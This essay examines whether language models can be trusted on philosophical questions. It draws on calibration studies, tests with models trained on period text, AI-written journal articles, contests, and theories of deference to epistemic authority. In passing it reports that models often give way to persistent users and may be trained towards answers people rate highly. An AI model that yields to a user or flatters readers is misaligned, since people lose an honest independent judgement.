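A source is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. A source can be well calibrated without being reliable. For example, a model that gives 50% to both answers on every yes-or-no question is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't indicate which answer is right.

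Calibration would nonetheless be the most useful skill for a model to carry over from questions with known answers to philosophy. If a model were as well calibrated in philosophy as a good forecaster is about rain, a philosopher could ask how confident it was and use that number instead of estimating its reliability separately.

The closest thing to a test on contested questions comes from economics. *Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) compared 15 models with a panel of leading academic economists who vote on propositions about topics such as trade, taxes and inflation. The data include 885 propositions and 45,983 votes by 179 economists, collected between 2011 and January 2026. Each model was told it was an expert academic economist, then chose one of five answers, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and rated its confidence from 1 to 10. An answer counted as correct if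 it matched the economists' most common answer.

To measure calibration, Gürdal and Torul grouped answers by stated confidence, compared the average confidence in each group with the share of correct answers, and averaged the gaps. The average gap was 6 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and 39 for Grok 4.1. The economists' gap was 22 points, and 13 of the 15 models had a smaller one.

This comparison is unfair to the economists. If an economist is very sure of a minority view and turns out to be right, the measure still counts her as wrong and overconfident. The most confident economists matched the majority less often than moderately confident ones, probably because people who dissent from their colleagues tend to feel strongly about it. So the result mainly shows that the models' confidence predicted agreement with most economists better than the economists' own confidence did.

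Averages also don't show how well calibrated the models were on divisive questions. On the third of the propositions that most divided the economists, Grok 4, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 still had more matches when they were more confident. For Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku, confidence was almost unrelated to matches. Since philosophers' central questions are mostly divisive, calibration on easy questions would be a poor guide to calibration in philosophy, at least for some models.

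### What happened when the economists were divided

The models did worse by this measure when the economists disagreed more. They picked the economists' most common answer between 45% (Grok 4.1) and 65% (Gemini 3.0 Flash) of the time, and most models were within one step of it on at least 90% of the propositions. But for each extra point of spread in the economists' votes on the five-point scale, the models' average distance from the most common answer grew by about 0.43 points. The models also did worse on recent propositions, which Gürdal and Torul found was mostly because economists disagreed more about them.

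Models may be good at repeating settled opinion and bad at working out difficult questions. Gürdal and Torul come close to this view when they say that models' apparent expertise is often an illusion that depends on how much relevant text was in the training data. If this is right, there is reason to doubt that success on settled questions carries over to philosophy.

The study doesn't establish this, though, because it measures whether answers match the experts' rather than whether they are true, as Gürdal and Torul acknowledge. Suppose 40% of the economists agree with a proposition, 35% are uncertain and 25% disagree. A model that answers "uncertain" counts as wrong, although that may be the most sensible answer. When experts are divided, everyone, including the experts, will match their most common answer less often. By this measure the economists were right only 52% of the time, and 13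 of the models did better. A machine that always gave the economists' most common answer would have scored 100%, so beating them isn't evidence of superior insight either.

The models also agreed with each other more than the economists did. On average, two models gave the same answer 69% of the time, and two economists 39%. On the most divisive third of the propositions, the figures were 61% and 31%. So the models weren't simply guessing when the economists were divided. But their agreement, like their agreement on the PhilPapers Survey, could come from good reasoning or from similar training.

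These models were mostly from 2025 and early 2026. They answered a single prompt, most without extended reasoning, so the result is at best weak evidence about current models.

### Consistency

Consistency is the only part of a model's track record that we can check in philosophy itself. If a model contradicts itself on related questions, at least one of its answers is wrong, even if we don't know which. Cooper and colleagues already include consistency in their index.

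But a consistent set of answers can be entirely false, and it can even be less accurate than an inconsistent one. Suppose that free will is incompatible with determinism, that determinism is false and that we have free will. Here are two thinkers' answers:

| Question | Truth (supposed) | First thinker | Second thinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would determinism rule out free will? | Yes | Yes | No |
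| Is determinism true? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Do we have free will? | Yes | Yes | No |

The first thinker contradicts himself, since his first two answers imply that we have no free will, but he is right about two of the three questions. The second thinker is wrong about all three, though she is consistent, because she could hold that something other than determinism deprives us of free will.

Bentham's Bulldog similarly argues that careful reflection may only make a system more coherent, so a system that started from the wrong assumptions may stay wrong. Training could easily produce a coherent but mistaken model, since developers can automatically measure and penalise contradictions. A Kantian model and a utilitarian model could both get a perfect score for consistency, so testing for it is better for excluding bad philosophers than for identifying good ones.

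### Philosophical questions that were later settled

The most direct track record would come from philosophical questions that now have accepted answers. Bentham's Bulldog suggests supplementing Shulman's plan with cases where we are confident which view is right. The commenter at Forethought asks what method we would use to decide which answers are right. On some questions there is enough agreement that this isn't a serious problem, but present-day models have already read the answers to those questions. If a model answers that logical positivism fails, it might be repeating a textbook.

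One remedy is to train a model only on texts written before the question was settled. Shulman suggests this for science, and asks whether a system with all the data from 1900 could have predicted quantum mechanics. In philosophy, the definition of knowledge would be a good question to test this way. According to the New Statesman (2024), English-speaking philosophers had reached a relatively settled view by 1963 that knowledge is justified true belief, though the history is disputed. That year, Edmund Gettier published a short article with counterexamples similar to the stopped clock. In one, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a job, and he knows that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. He concludes that the person who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith gets the job instead, and he also happens to have ten coins in his pocket. Smith's belief was true and justified,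 but most philosophers agree that he didn't know it.

A test with a model trained only on text from before 1963 could go like this:

1. Ask the model whether knowledge is justified true belief. If it says yes, it is no worse than most philosophers of the time.
2. Ask it many times for a case of justified true belief that isn't knowledge, and have philosophers judge the cases.
3. Describe Smith's situation and ask whether he knows that the person who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket.
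4. Ask for counterexamples to good definitions too, such as that a triangle is a closed figure with three straight sides. A model that claims to have refuted these as well will object to anything.

Success at the second step would be impressive, because many able philosophers had thought about knowledge without publishing such a case, whereas the third step would show only that the model can recognise the problem once someone else has found it.

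Nobody appears to have published a test like this. Researchers have built several suitable kinds of model, but have mostly tested them on other things. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, present a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They tested it on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events, and it assigned lower probability to descriptions of events after 1930. They also showed versions of the model some computer programs and asked for new ones. The models sometimes succeeded, but only with one-line programs or small changes to the examples. Levine and colleagues propose testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions and discoveries, and mention Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation, but they don't report results.

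Other projects have focused on testing whether the date limit holds. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) uses 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025, because a model that can recall an event from after its cutoff must have seen later text or guessed well. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) does something similar for Classical Chinese, with histories that cover the years before and after the cutoff. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) studied the pre-1931 model's effect on people in *Time Machine Experiments*. They found that talking to the model made participants less inclined to think that the past was more moral than the present.

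### Problems with the dated test

Yakura and colleagues say that instructions to pretend that it is an earlier time don't reliably remove a model's later knowledge, so telling a current model to pretend that it is 1962 may not work, though it would be much cheaper. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) likewise found that prompted models didn't write convincingly as people of the past, and concluded that only training on period texts guarantees that a model is free of later ideas.

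Even that guarantee depends on dating the texts correctly. An old book may have a modern introduction, and a single footnote about Gettier could spoil the test. Levine and colleagues' pre-1931 model knows some details of the Second World War and the United Nations, which shows that later text got through their filter. They also used current Claude models to help turn it into a chatbot, so it would be safer to test the version from before that stage.

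A further complication is that parts of the debate about knowledge are older than 1963. Verhaegh (2025) argues in *Justified True Belief* that present-day epistemologists wrongly assume the search for necessary and sufficient conditions for knowledge began with Gettier. Russell published his stopped-clock example in 1948, so a model trained on everything up to 1962 could have learned it from him. A cutoff in 1930 would exclude the example, but the model would also miss three decades of philosophy that Gettier could read.

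Existing dated models are probably too weak for a failure to mean much. All their training text comes from scanned paper, and Levine and colleagues found that text from ordinary scanning software was only 30% as useful for training as text that people had transcribed, or about 70% after some cleaning. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that, in their model's answers, a second world war is unlikely and 2026 is a world of steamships and railways. If that model failed to refute the accepted definition of knowledge, we would learn little about GPT-6 Astra. Levine and colleagues planned a larger model for the summer of 2026 and estimate that there is enough old text for one about as capable as the original ChatGPT, which is far behind current models.

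A success would be more informative, but it would be only one result. Researchers could add other settled questions, each with its own cutoff, though perhaps not many. If a model got eight out of ten right, its true success rate on such questions could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 97%. The questions that philosophers have settled may also be unusual. One thought experiment was enough to refute the old definition of knowledge, but philosophers still disagree about free will after centuries of thought experiments.

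### How likely does carry-over have to be?

We don't need to be sure that a model's skill carries over to philosophy before it becomes the better source to rely on. Suppose that a model would be right about 70% of disputed philosophical questions if its skill carries over and 40% if it doesn't, while philosophers are right about 50%. Let p be the probability that the skill carries over. The model's overall chance of being right is then:

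0.7p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.3p

This is greater than 0.5 when p is greater than one third. So someone who had to choose between the model's answer and a typical philosopher's, and knew nothing else, should choose the model's even if she thought its skill probably didn't carry over.

All of these numbers are invented, and nobody has measured any of them. Small changes to them make a large difference:

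| Model right if skill carries over | Model right if it doesn't | Philosophers right | Model is the better bet when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 40% | 50% | 1/3 |
| 70% | 30% | 50% | 1/2 |
| 70% | 40% | 60% | 2/3 |
| 70% | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The last row matters because even if a model's other skills are useless in philosophy, it can still repeat what most philosophers think. On questions with two possible answers, the majority view may be at least as reliable as the average philosopher. If so, a user would lose nothing by asking the model, however unlikely it is that its other skills carry over to philosophy. But if post-training has pushed the model towards safe or popular answers, it could do worse than the philosophers it learned from.

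The calculation also shows how useful the dated test could be. Suppose p starts at one third, and that a model would pass the test with a probability of 0.6 if its skill carries over and 0.2 if it doesn't. If it passes, p rises to:

(1/3 × 0.6) / (1/3 × 0.6 + 2/3 × 0.2) = 0.6

The model's chance of being right about a disputed question would rise from 50% to 58%. These inputs are also invented, but even an inconclusive test can change which source is more likely to be right.

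Bentham's Bulldog gives one actual estimate, a probability of perhaps 60% that people could in principle develop AI systems able to find out what is true about major moral questions. It would be a mistake to use this as p for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, because it is about what people could eventually build, possibly by methods nobody has thought of yet. A person could accept it and still think that a current model's success in mathematics is almost no evidence that it is good at ethics.

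## Can philosophers' judgement of a model's work establish its standing?

Philosophers can also assess a model by reading what it writes, which is mostly how they assess each other. Journals ask specialists whether a submission is good enough to print, and departments hire people whose work their members admire. Someone who wanted to rank a model in this way could argue:

1. Specialists judge the model's work to be as good as professional philosophers' work.
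2. Anyone whose work specialists judge to be that good is about as likely to be right as professional philosophers are.
3. So the model is about as likely to be right as professional philosophers are.

### An article mostly by Claude

In August 2026, Philosophy & Public Affairs, a leading journal of moral and political philosophy, knowingly published an article that Claude had mostly written. Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, supplied the thesis. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, he compares himself to a "heavy-handed supervisor" writing with a PhD student. He focused the topic, developed some of the arguments, edited some of the prose, corrected some errors and approved the drafts, and Claude did the rest. The journal named Goldstein as the author and mentioned Claude in the acknowledgements.

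Goldstein and the journal's editor-in-chief, Jason Brennan, both described the article as an experiment. Later that month the journal banned AI-authored content. Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content* quotes the explanation that journals spread new knowledge but also identify and credential talented researchers, and that there are few other ways to do that. This reason doesn't concern the article's quality, so the ban is no evidence that the article was bad.

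The case shows that a 2026 model can write most of an article good enough for a leading journal if an experienced philosopher tells it what to argue and corrects its mistakes. The effect of the corrections is hard to measure but could be large. If an article has ten steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, only about 35% of its articles will be free of mistakes (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). A supervisor who catches nearly every mistake could get good articles from a model that usually fails on its own.

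We also can't infer a success rate from one published article without knowing how many similar articles philosophers have submitted and how many of those journals rejected. Brennan saw the publication as an experiment, so he may have had reasons to accept the article that wouldn't apply to an ordinary submission.

The economist John Quiggin divided the work with a model in a similar way, though he doesn't plan to submit the result. *Ravens and robots* (John Q, 2026) started from a puzzle about evidence. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven". A white shoe fits the second claim, so it seems seeing one should make us slightly more confident that all ravens are black. Quiggin objected by imagining a world with just one raven and one shoe. If their colours are independent, seeing the shoe tells us nothing about the raven.

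He learned from OpenAI's Deep Research that the statistician I. J. Good had published a more complicated version of this objection in the 1960s. The model then defended the majority view so vigorously that he had to refine his own, but it eventually agreed with him, as he says language models usually do. He reports that the finished paper "looks like the standard product". The model was clearly useful to him, but if it would have agreed with any persistent user, its agreement is not evidence that he is right about the ravens.

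### Good papers and good philosophers

Eva, Hadsell and Huitt, in *Publishing Robots*, disagree with the journal's reason for its ban. They argue that a philosophy journal's main purpose is to spread excellent philosophy, so editors should judge a paper by its excellence, not by its author. They imagine that Bob wakes up to find he has written an excellent paper in his sleep. They expect most readers to agree that a journal should publish it, and they would say the same if Bob had produced it by hitting keys at random for half an hour.

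This may be right about what journals should publish, but it also shows why a published paper can be poor evidence of its author's ability. If Bob hit the keys at random, his paper could be as good as any in the journal, but nobody should expect his next one to contain a single sentence. We normally infer that the author of an excellent paper is an excellent philosopher because hardly anyone else writes one. When a philosopher and a model produce a paper together, we can't tell how much credit each deserves unless we know who did what.

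Eva and colleagues also propose that a human sponsor vouch for every AI submission. Journals might let each philosopher sponsor only one a year. This would limit referees' workload, but it would make the published papers a worse guide to the model's ability, because each sponsor would submit only the best paper the model had produced.

### Is human authorship evidence of quality?

Eric Schwitzgebel, who helped to test how philosophers judge the boxcar cases, thinks that journals should reject AI-written submissions. He argues that an expert's text is better evidence than the same text from a model, because experts choose words with a sensitivity they may not be aware of (quoted in Daily Nous). A philosopher who reads a model's draft and simply agrees with it doesn't exercise that sensitivity, because it is easy to let a roughly suitable word stand once it is on the page.

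Dale Miller replies that human authorship is useful evidence when deciding whether to read an unknown paper from the internet, but much less useful once a journal such as Ethics has published the paper. Another commenter, "Grumpy Logician", answers that published papers vary greatly in quality, so it still helps to know who wrote them.

Who is right depends on how good referees are. Suppose that 20% of human submissions and 4% of AI submissions are good, and that referees accept half of the good papers from either source. The chance that an accepted paper is good then depends on how many bad ones they let through:

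| Share of bad papers that referees accept | Accepted human paper is good | Accepted AI paper is good |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 71% | 29% |
| 0.5% | 96% | 81% |

These figures are invented, but the pattern is general. If referees almost never accept a bad paper, it hardly matters who wrote an accepted one, as Miller says. If they make more mistakes, an accepted AI paper is much less likely to be good than an accepted human one, because more of the AI submissions were bad. Weinberg (2026), in *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research*, reports that AI-generated submissions have already flooded some journals. He also mentions referees' reports written by AI. An acceptance based on such a report is partly a model's opinion of the paper, so it can't be counted as a philosopher's judgement.

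Schwitzgebel's argument can't be used to rank models because it assumes a ranking. He says that human experts "think differently and better than LLMs". If so, human authorship is a sign of good work, but if models came to write better philosophy than most people, AI authorship would be one instead.

Knowing who wrote a paper can also change how a reader judges it. One commenter at Daily Nous describes getting stuck on difficult passages by Claude and having no confidence that they made sense. With human authors, the same reader had always assumed that a hard passage would be worth the effort. This is a reasonable policy for a busy reader, but it is a problem when comparing papers, because a judge may work through an obscure paragraph by a respected colleague and mark down the same paragraph from a model.

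### Greco's report and Leiter's doubts

The epistemologist Daniel Greco has done paid work for AI companies that involved looking for mistakes in models' philosophy. Leiter Reports' *Philosopher Daniel Greco is training AI systems to replace him* quotes him as saying that finding mistakes in the best models' work now takes hours of expert effort and usually requires a misleading prompt, and that the mistakes are less blatant than they used to be.

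Greco was more struck by what models do when he isn't trying to trick them. He asked one what difficulties arise in combining analytic functionalism with the argument from design. The argument from design concludes that the world is the work of a mind, and it isn't obvious how a functionalist, who defines mental states by what they do, would account for a mind with no body. Greco says that a model typically sees what he is getting at and answers better than he would expect from his graduate students, whom he rates very highly. People seldom discuss the two topics together, so he infers that the model has to reason its way to a new answer.

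Brian Leiter, who runs the blog, inserted "[sic]" after the word "reason" because he thinks language models only mimic reasoning. This difference would affect reliability only if the imitation gave worse answers to some questions. It might work only on familiar questions, so Greco chose an unfamiliar one. But Greco's question may be less new than he thinks, because William Alston published an article in 1985 about whether functionalist accounts of the mind can apply to God, and a model could have learned a good deal from the discussion that followed.

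The blog's readers report different experiences with language models. One, who uses the free version of Claude, finds that its first answers seem reasonable but don't withstand questioning. Another pays for a leading model and finds it good at giving an overview and spotting tensions between ideas, but unable to outline a good epistemology paper from scratch. A third gave a model several of their own papers and asked for a new one in the same style. This reader didn't think the new paper was very good, but admitted that ego might have affected their judgement.

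These reports conflict less than they seem to. The readers used different models, and Greco was praising answers to a question he had already thought of. Much of the work was seeing that functionalism might cause trouble for the argument from design, and he did that himself. His report is good evidence that models can answer a specialist's question at the level of a strong graduate student, but weaker evidence about whether they can find questions worth asking. He also knew which answers came from a model, and he compared them with what he would expect from his students, not with anything they had actually written.

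### Imitating a philosopher and pleasing readers

The best-known blind comparison is now mainly of historical interest. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser trained GPT-3 further on the writings of Daniel Dennett. They put ten philosophical questions to Dennett and to the model, and kept four of the model's answers to each question without picking the best ones. Readers had to find Dennett's answer among the five. Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work were right 51% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, but the experimenters had expected 80%. On two questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's. People with no special knowledge of philosophy did little better than chance at a similar task.

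Eva and colleagues conclude that AI can already emulate analytic philosophers in a "passable and compelling way". The experiment measured only emulation, because nobody asked the experts which answer was best or whether any was true. A competent thinker can also fail the test. A model whose answers were much better than Dennett's might be easy to pick out, just as a calculator would be in an arithmetic contest because it never makes a mistake.

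In *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise* (2025), Danica Dillion and colleagues showed ordinary Americans ethical advice from GPT-4o and from The Ethicist, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. The readers rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

High ratings show that people like the advice, but people can like bad advice, as when patients like a doctor who gives them antibiotics for a cold. Readers can't rate advice for correctness unless they know what the correct advice is, and people who write to an ethicist, or read one, are often unsure. Developers also use people's ratings in post-training, so a model has been trained extensively to produce answers that people rate highly. Appiah has had to please newspaper readers too, but he hasn't been trained on their ratings in this way.

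### The AI Philosophy Competition

Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley, of the National University of Singapore, have organised a contest to find out how good AI is at philosophy. According to Daily Nous' *Testing AI's Philosophical Writing with a Contest*, they want philosophers to be able to see how the models were tested. Goodsell and Thornley set these rules:

- Each entrant may submit up to three original essays on any philosophical topic.
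- AI must generate most of each essay, but people may give it some guidance.
- Each entrant must also submit a report explaining how they produced the essays.

The deadline for entries was 31 October 2026, and the results are due at the end of January 2027. The prizes are $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, and the judges can award another $5,000 for creative methods. Forethought provides the money and also published Bentham's Bulldog's post on Shulman's plan. The first twelve judges include David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves, John Hawthorne, Branden Fitelson and Greco.

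Leiter Reports' *AI Philosophy Competition* calls the panel good but skewed towards technical areas, where one might expect language models to do better. Leiter thinks the judges may find either that the essays are not very good or that AI-assisted formal epistemology, for example, is as good as the real thing. In the second case, he jokes, departments can stop hiring formal epistemologists.

If the judges dislike the essays, that will be some evidence against the models, since anyone could enter and use any method. It won't be conclusive, because a first prize of $3,000 may have attracted few skilled entrants, and models released later may do better.

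If the judges admire the winning essay, it will show that someone using AI for most of the work can produce an essay that good. The prize would show less than the judges' comments, because a mediocre essay could win if the others were worse. Goodsell and Thornley's announcement doesn't mention any human essays for comparison, so the judges would have to compare the entries with their memories of good papers. The judges also know that AI generated the entries, which could make them harsher or more easily impressed.

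A winning essay also won't show how good a model's work usually is. Suppose that one in a hundred of a model's essays is excellent. An entrant who generates 100 essays has a 63% chance of getting at least one excellent one (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63), and an entrant who generates 500 has a 99% chance. The judges then select again from the entries. Kenny Easwaran, another of the judges, gives a real example in the Daily Nous discussion. Someone at OpenAI told him about generating roughly 1,000 mathematical papers in a few weeks. Several dozen seemed to contain correct proofs of unsolved problems that people cared about, but only about ten were worth reading.

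It would be unfair to compare a model's average essay with philosophers' published papers, because philosophers also throw away bad drafts. However, if an entrant reads 100 of the model's essays and recognises the excellent one, that person has supplied much of the philosophical judgement. If the model picks the essay itself, its ability to choose well is part of its competence. The entrants' reports should help the judges tell these cases apart. But even a model that can win the competition may give a poor answer to a student who asks it a question only once.

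### From good arguments to true conclusions

Even if specialists judged a model's work to be as good as professional philosophers' work, the argument at the start of this section would still need its second premise, that such a model is about as likely to be right as those philosophers are. But journals publish good papers for opposite conclusions. Some defend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and others defend taking one, and at most one side is right. Referees can rightly accept papers from both sides because they judge how well each author argues, so an author could have every paper accepted and still be wrong in all of them.

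Philosophers treat each other as experts largely because of their publications, but there is a reason to ask more of a model. A philosopher usually considers several positions and defends the one she finds most plausible, so her choice of thesis reflects her judgement of the evidence. In the Philosophy & Public Affairs case, Goldstein chose the thesis. If he had given Claude the opposite thesis, it might have written an equally good article defending that one. The article is therefore evidence that Claude can argue, but hardly any evidence that its own verdicts are true.

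The second premise would be more plausible if the model had chosen its own side. Even then, we would have to assume that people who argue well tend to choose the right side, which sceptics about philosophy deny.

Judges may also prefer papers whose conclusions they share. In *Publication Prejudices* (1977), the psychologist Michael Mahoney asked 75 journal reviewers to assess manuscripts that described the same experiment but reported different results. The reviewers were strongly biased against results that conflicted with their own theories. Philosophers might do better, since they often have to assess arguments for views that they reject. In one case in the dataset of rated arguments, some raters with opposite views about a critique's conclusion agreed about its strength.

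A bias of this kind could change a competition's result. Suppose that every judge gives an extra ten points to essays on their own side, and that eight of twelve judges would take both boxes while four would take one. An essay for taking both boxes gains 6.7 points on average (8 × 10 / 12), and an essay for taking one box gains 3.3. With six judges from each camp, both essays gain five points and the bias cancels out. If a model mostly defends majority views, an unbalanced panel will make it look better than it is.

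### A better test

Bloom, in *Is it irresponsible for academics to refuse to use AI?*, suggests a simple way to decide whether AI improves a paper. Experts compare a version that the author wrote alone with one that the author wrote with AI, without knowing which is which. A similar comparison could test a model against philosophers:

1. Choose several disputed questions, such as Newcomb's problem, and have models and specialists write papers of the same length on each.
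2. Assign the sides at random, so that half of each group's papers on a question defend each answer.
3. Give the models a fixed prompt and no other human help. Enter their first papers, and enter the best of a hundred as a separate group.
4. Give each paper to equal numbers of judges from each side, without naming the author.
5. After the judges have scored a paper, ask them whether they think a model wrote it.

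The last step matters because judges may be able to tell which papers a model wrote. If they give low scores only to papers they correctly attribute to a model, they might be reacting to its style. An editor could rewrite every paper in the same plain prose, but if Schwitzgebel is right about how much experts convey by their choice of words, this would remove some of what the philosophers do best.

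Judges would also have to work without AI. *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (Daily Nous, July 2026) advised referees against using AI detectors, partly because their accuracy was questionable. Leading models now seem much better at identifying a text's source. *What the End of Anonymous Writing Means for Academia* (Weinberg 2026) describes a preprint in which models were given a single text and asked who wrote it. The best, Claude Fable 5.2, identified who wrote 56% of a set of private peer reviews. A judge who pasted a paper into such a model might learn that a human wrote it, and even which human, and be swayed by the author's reputation.

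Papers written without AI may be hard to find for the comparison. In Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026), Maximilian Noichl estimates that 12% of the philosophy published in 2026 involved some AI assistance, although the figure depends on the detector and how strictly it is set. Older articles would avoid this problem, but judges might recognise them and models might have been trained on them. Paying philosophers to write new papers under supervision would be safest.

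The prediction-market question *Will an AI produce encyclopedia-worthy philosophy by 2026?* proposes a smaller test that would compare ideas and leave out the prose. Three people with some training in philosophy would each rank four short summaries, three of ideas from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that were new to the judge and one of an idea from an AI. Bettors at one point gave the AI a 15% chance of success. The plan was to pick the AI's ideas to give it the best chance, which is fairer than it sounds because an encyclopedia also contains only the ideas that philosophers found worth keeping. However, three judges are too few to settle much.

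Even the full test would need many papers. If judges compared 50 pairs, each with one paper by a model and one by a philosopher, and preferred the model's paper in 25, the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 64%. It might therefore be clearly worse or clearly better than the philosophers. With 400 pairs, the range would shrink to about 45% to 55%. The test also assigns sides at random, so half of the papers on each yes-or-no question must defend the wrong answer, however highly the judges rate them.

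## What should each side believe when a model and philosophers disagree?

Suppose a philosopher who is right about 80% of yes-or-no questions in her field says that free will is compatible with determinism, and a model says that it isn't. How confident she should remain depends on how often the model is right:

| How often the model is right | Chance that she is right, once they disagree |
|---|---|
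| 90% (her superior) | 31% |
| 80% (her peer) | 50% |
| 60% (her inferior) | 73% |
| 50% (no better than a coin) | 80% |
| 40% (worse than a coin) | 86% |

In the third row, for example, the chance that she is right and the model is wrong is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, and the chance of the reverse is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. When they disagree, her chance of being right is therefore 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.12) = 0.73.

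So she should give even an inferior some weight, unless the model is no better than a coin flip. If it is worse than a coin flip, its disagreement should make her more confident. The table assumes that her errors and the model's are independent. If the model only repeats texts whose opinions she has already taken into account, she should move less. The steadfast view might also allow her to stay at 80% when a peer disagrees, though even Kelly would expect her to give a superior considerable weight.

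### A peer among many

A model that is the peer of every philosopher is still only one voice. Suppose eight philosophers answer yes to a question and two answer no, and each is independently right 60% of the time. Starting from even odds, each yes multiplies the odds by 1.5 and each no divides them by 1.5. The six extra votes for yes give odds of 1.5⁶ = 11.4 to 1, or a probability of 0.92. If a model that is also right 60% of the time answers no, the probability falls only to 0.88. The philosophers in the majority hardly need to move. The model, on learning how they voted, should report that yes is much more likely, although it would have answered no by itself. (The change would normally last only for that conversation.)

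Several philosophers who disagree with a model can together outweigh it, even if it is superior to each of them. If the model is right 90% of the time and each philosopher is right 60% of the time, the model's verdict gives odds of 9 to 1 in favor of its answer. That outweighs five independent philosophers who all disagree with it (7.6 to 1), but not six (11.4 to 1).

This arithmetic does not work for a bare majority. If 520 philosophers answer yes and 480 answer no, the lead of 40 votes would give odds of about 11 million to 1, which is absurd for a question that divides the profession almost evenly. If the philosophers were independent and right 60% of the time, about 600 of the 1,000 would be on the correct side, and so close a split would almost never happen. They must therefore be less reliable on this question or have influenced one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes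 that some philosophical beliefs are correlated with going to certain schools.

Suppose the thousand opinions are worth only as much as ten independent ones that split in the same proportion, 5.2 to 4.8. The odds for yes are then 1.5^0.4, or about 1.18 to 1. If a model that is right 60% of the time had answered no, counting its answer lowers the odds to 0.78 to 1, a probability of 0.44 for yes. The model may still favour no, but only slightly. An inferior model that was right just 52% of the time would have to side with the majority.

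Philosophers are closely split on Newcomb's problem, with only 55.6% of those who took a side saying they would take both boxes. A model that is their peer and favours one box needn't switch because of that figure. Its verdict may also already reflect philosophers' opinions, because it learned from their writing, in which case adjusting for those opinions would count them twice. A cautious model would report both its own verdict and how philosophers are divided, so that users can weigh them for themselves.

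### If the model is the superior

A superior has to be much more reliable than the other side before people would call it an authority. Jäger (2022) says in *Epistemic Authority* that someone who is right 80% of the time wouldn't normally be an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time. So suppose the model is right about 90% of questions and the philosopher about 70%.

Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, argues that when a human authority believes something, that fact should replace your own reasons for or against it, not just be added to them. You needn't forget your own reasons, but they no longer support your belief. She adapted this idea, called pre-emption, from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority.

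On her account, you should treat someone as an authority if you conscientiously judge that you are more likely to reach the truth by believing what they believe than by trying to work it out yourself. Her alternative test is whether believing what they believe is more likely to give you a belief that survives your own conscientious reflection. This test is easier to apply in philosophy, because philosophers can notice which of their beliefs they later gave up, but a false belief can survive a lifetime of reflection.

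Raz's argument for pre-emption is based on track records. Suppose a philosopher and a model answer 100 yes-or-no questions, the philosopher gets 70 right and the model gets 90 right, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on about 34 questions, and the model will be right on 27 of those. If the philosopher always adopts the model's answer, she gets 90 right. If she keeps her own answer in a random half of the disagreements, she gets 80.

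Her own reasons can improve on this score only if they help her recognise the model's mistakes. If she overruled the model ten times and was right six times, she would get 92. But she is right in only seven of the 34 disagreements, so those ten would have to include six of the seven.

Sometimes recognising a mistake is easy. If an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible tonight, but a layperson looks up at a clear sky and can't see it, she may rely on her own eyes. Jäger reports that even Constantin and Grundmann, who defend pre-emption, accept this. A philosopher is in a similar position when a model calls an argument valid and she can show with a truth table that it isn't.

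Pre-emption works less well as a guide to how confident she should be. If she replaces her own reasons, she should be 90% confident in every answer. But when she and the model agree, they are right 63 times out of 66, or 95%. When they disagree, the model is right 27 times out of 34, or 79%. If she kept her own opinion in the calculation, she would give the same answers but know which were more likely to be right. Katherine Dormandy similarly argues that your reasons and an authority's belief together support a claim better than the authority's belief alone. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) had already objected that pre-emption gives especially bad results when the two sides agree.

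Defenders of pre-emption answer that an authority has probably considered your reasons already, so you would count them twice if you also weighed them yourself. Jäger's general criticism understates the strength of this reply when the authority is a language model. If the philosopher's only reasons come from famous articles, they were very likely in the model's training data, but an argument that nobody has published may not have been.

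Jäger retells a story by the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully planned a flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor called the plan nonsense, told him to take another route at 5,500 feet, and set off without explaining. Bocheński obeyed, but he couldn't tell whether the instructor had considered his reasons. A philosopher who disagrees with a model is in a better position, because she can give it her reasons and ask again. If the model then changes its verdict, though, she has to work out whether her reasons were good or the model was just giving in, as Quiggin says models usually do with him.

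### An intermediate view about AI

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) rejects pre-emption for AI systems. He worries that people who see how often an AI is right will assume it has considered everything they know. He also thinks they will struggle to notice its failures, because it shows no hesitation or self-doubt, and will have no reasons left if they drop their own for an unexplained output. These last two worries apply better to a program that labels X-rays than to a language model, which can express doubt and write out an argument, even if that argument isn't what produced its verdict.

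Lange proposes that people should add the AI's output to their own reasons. In practice, he would have them defer to an AI with a proven advantage unless one of these conditions holds:

- The question is outside the field in which people have validated the AI.
- There is evidence that the AI is systematically biased or keeps making mistakes.
- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees with it.
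- The user has reasons that the AI plausibly didn't consider.

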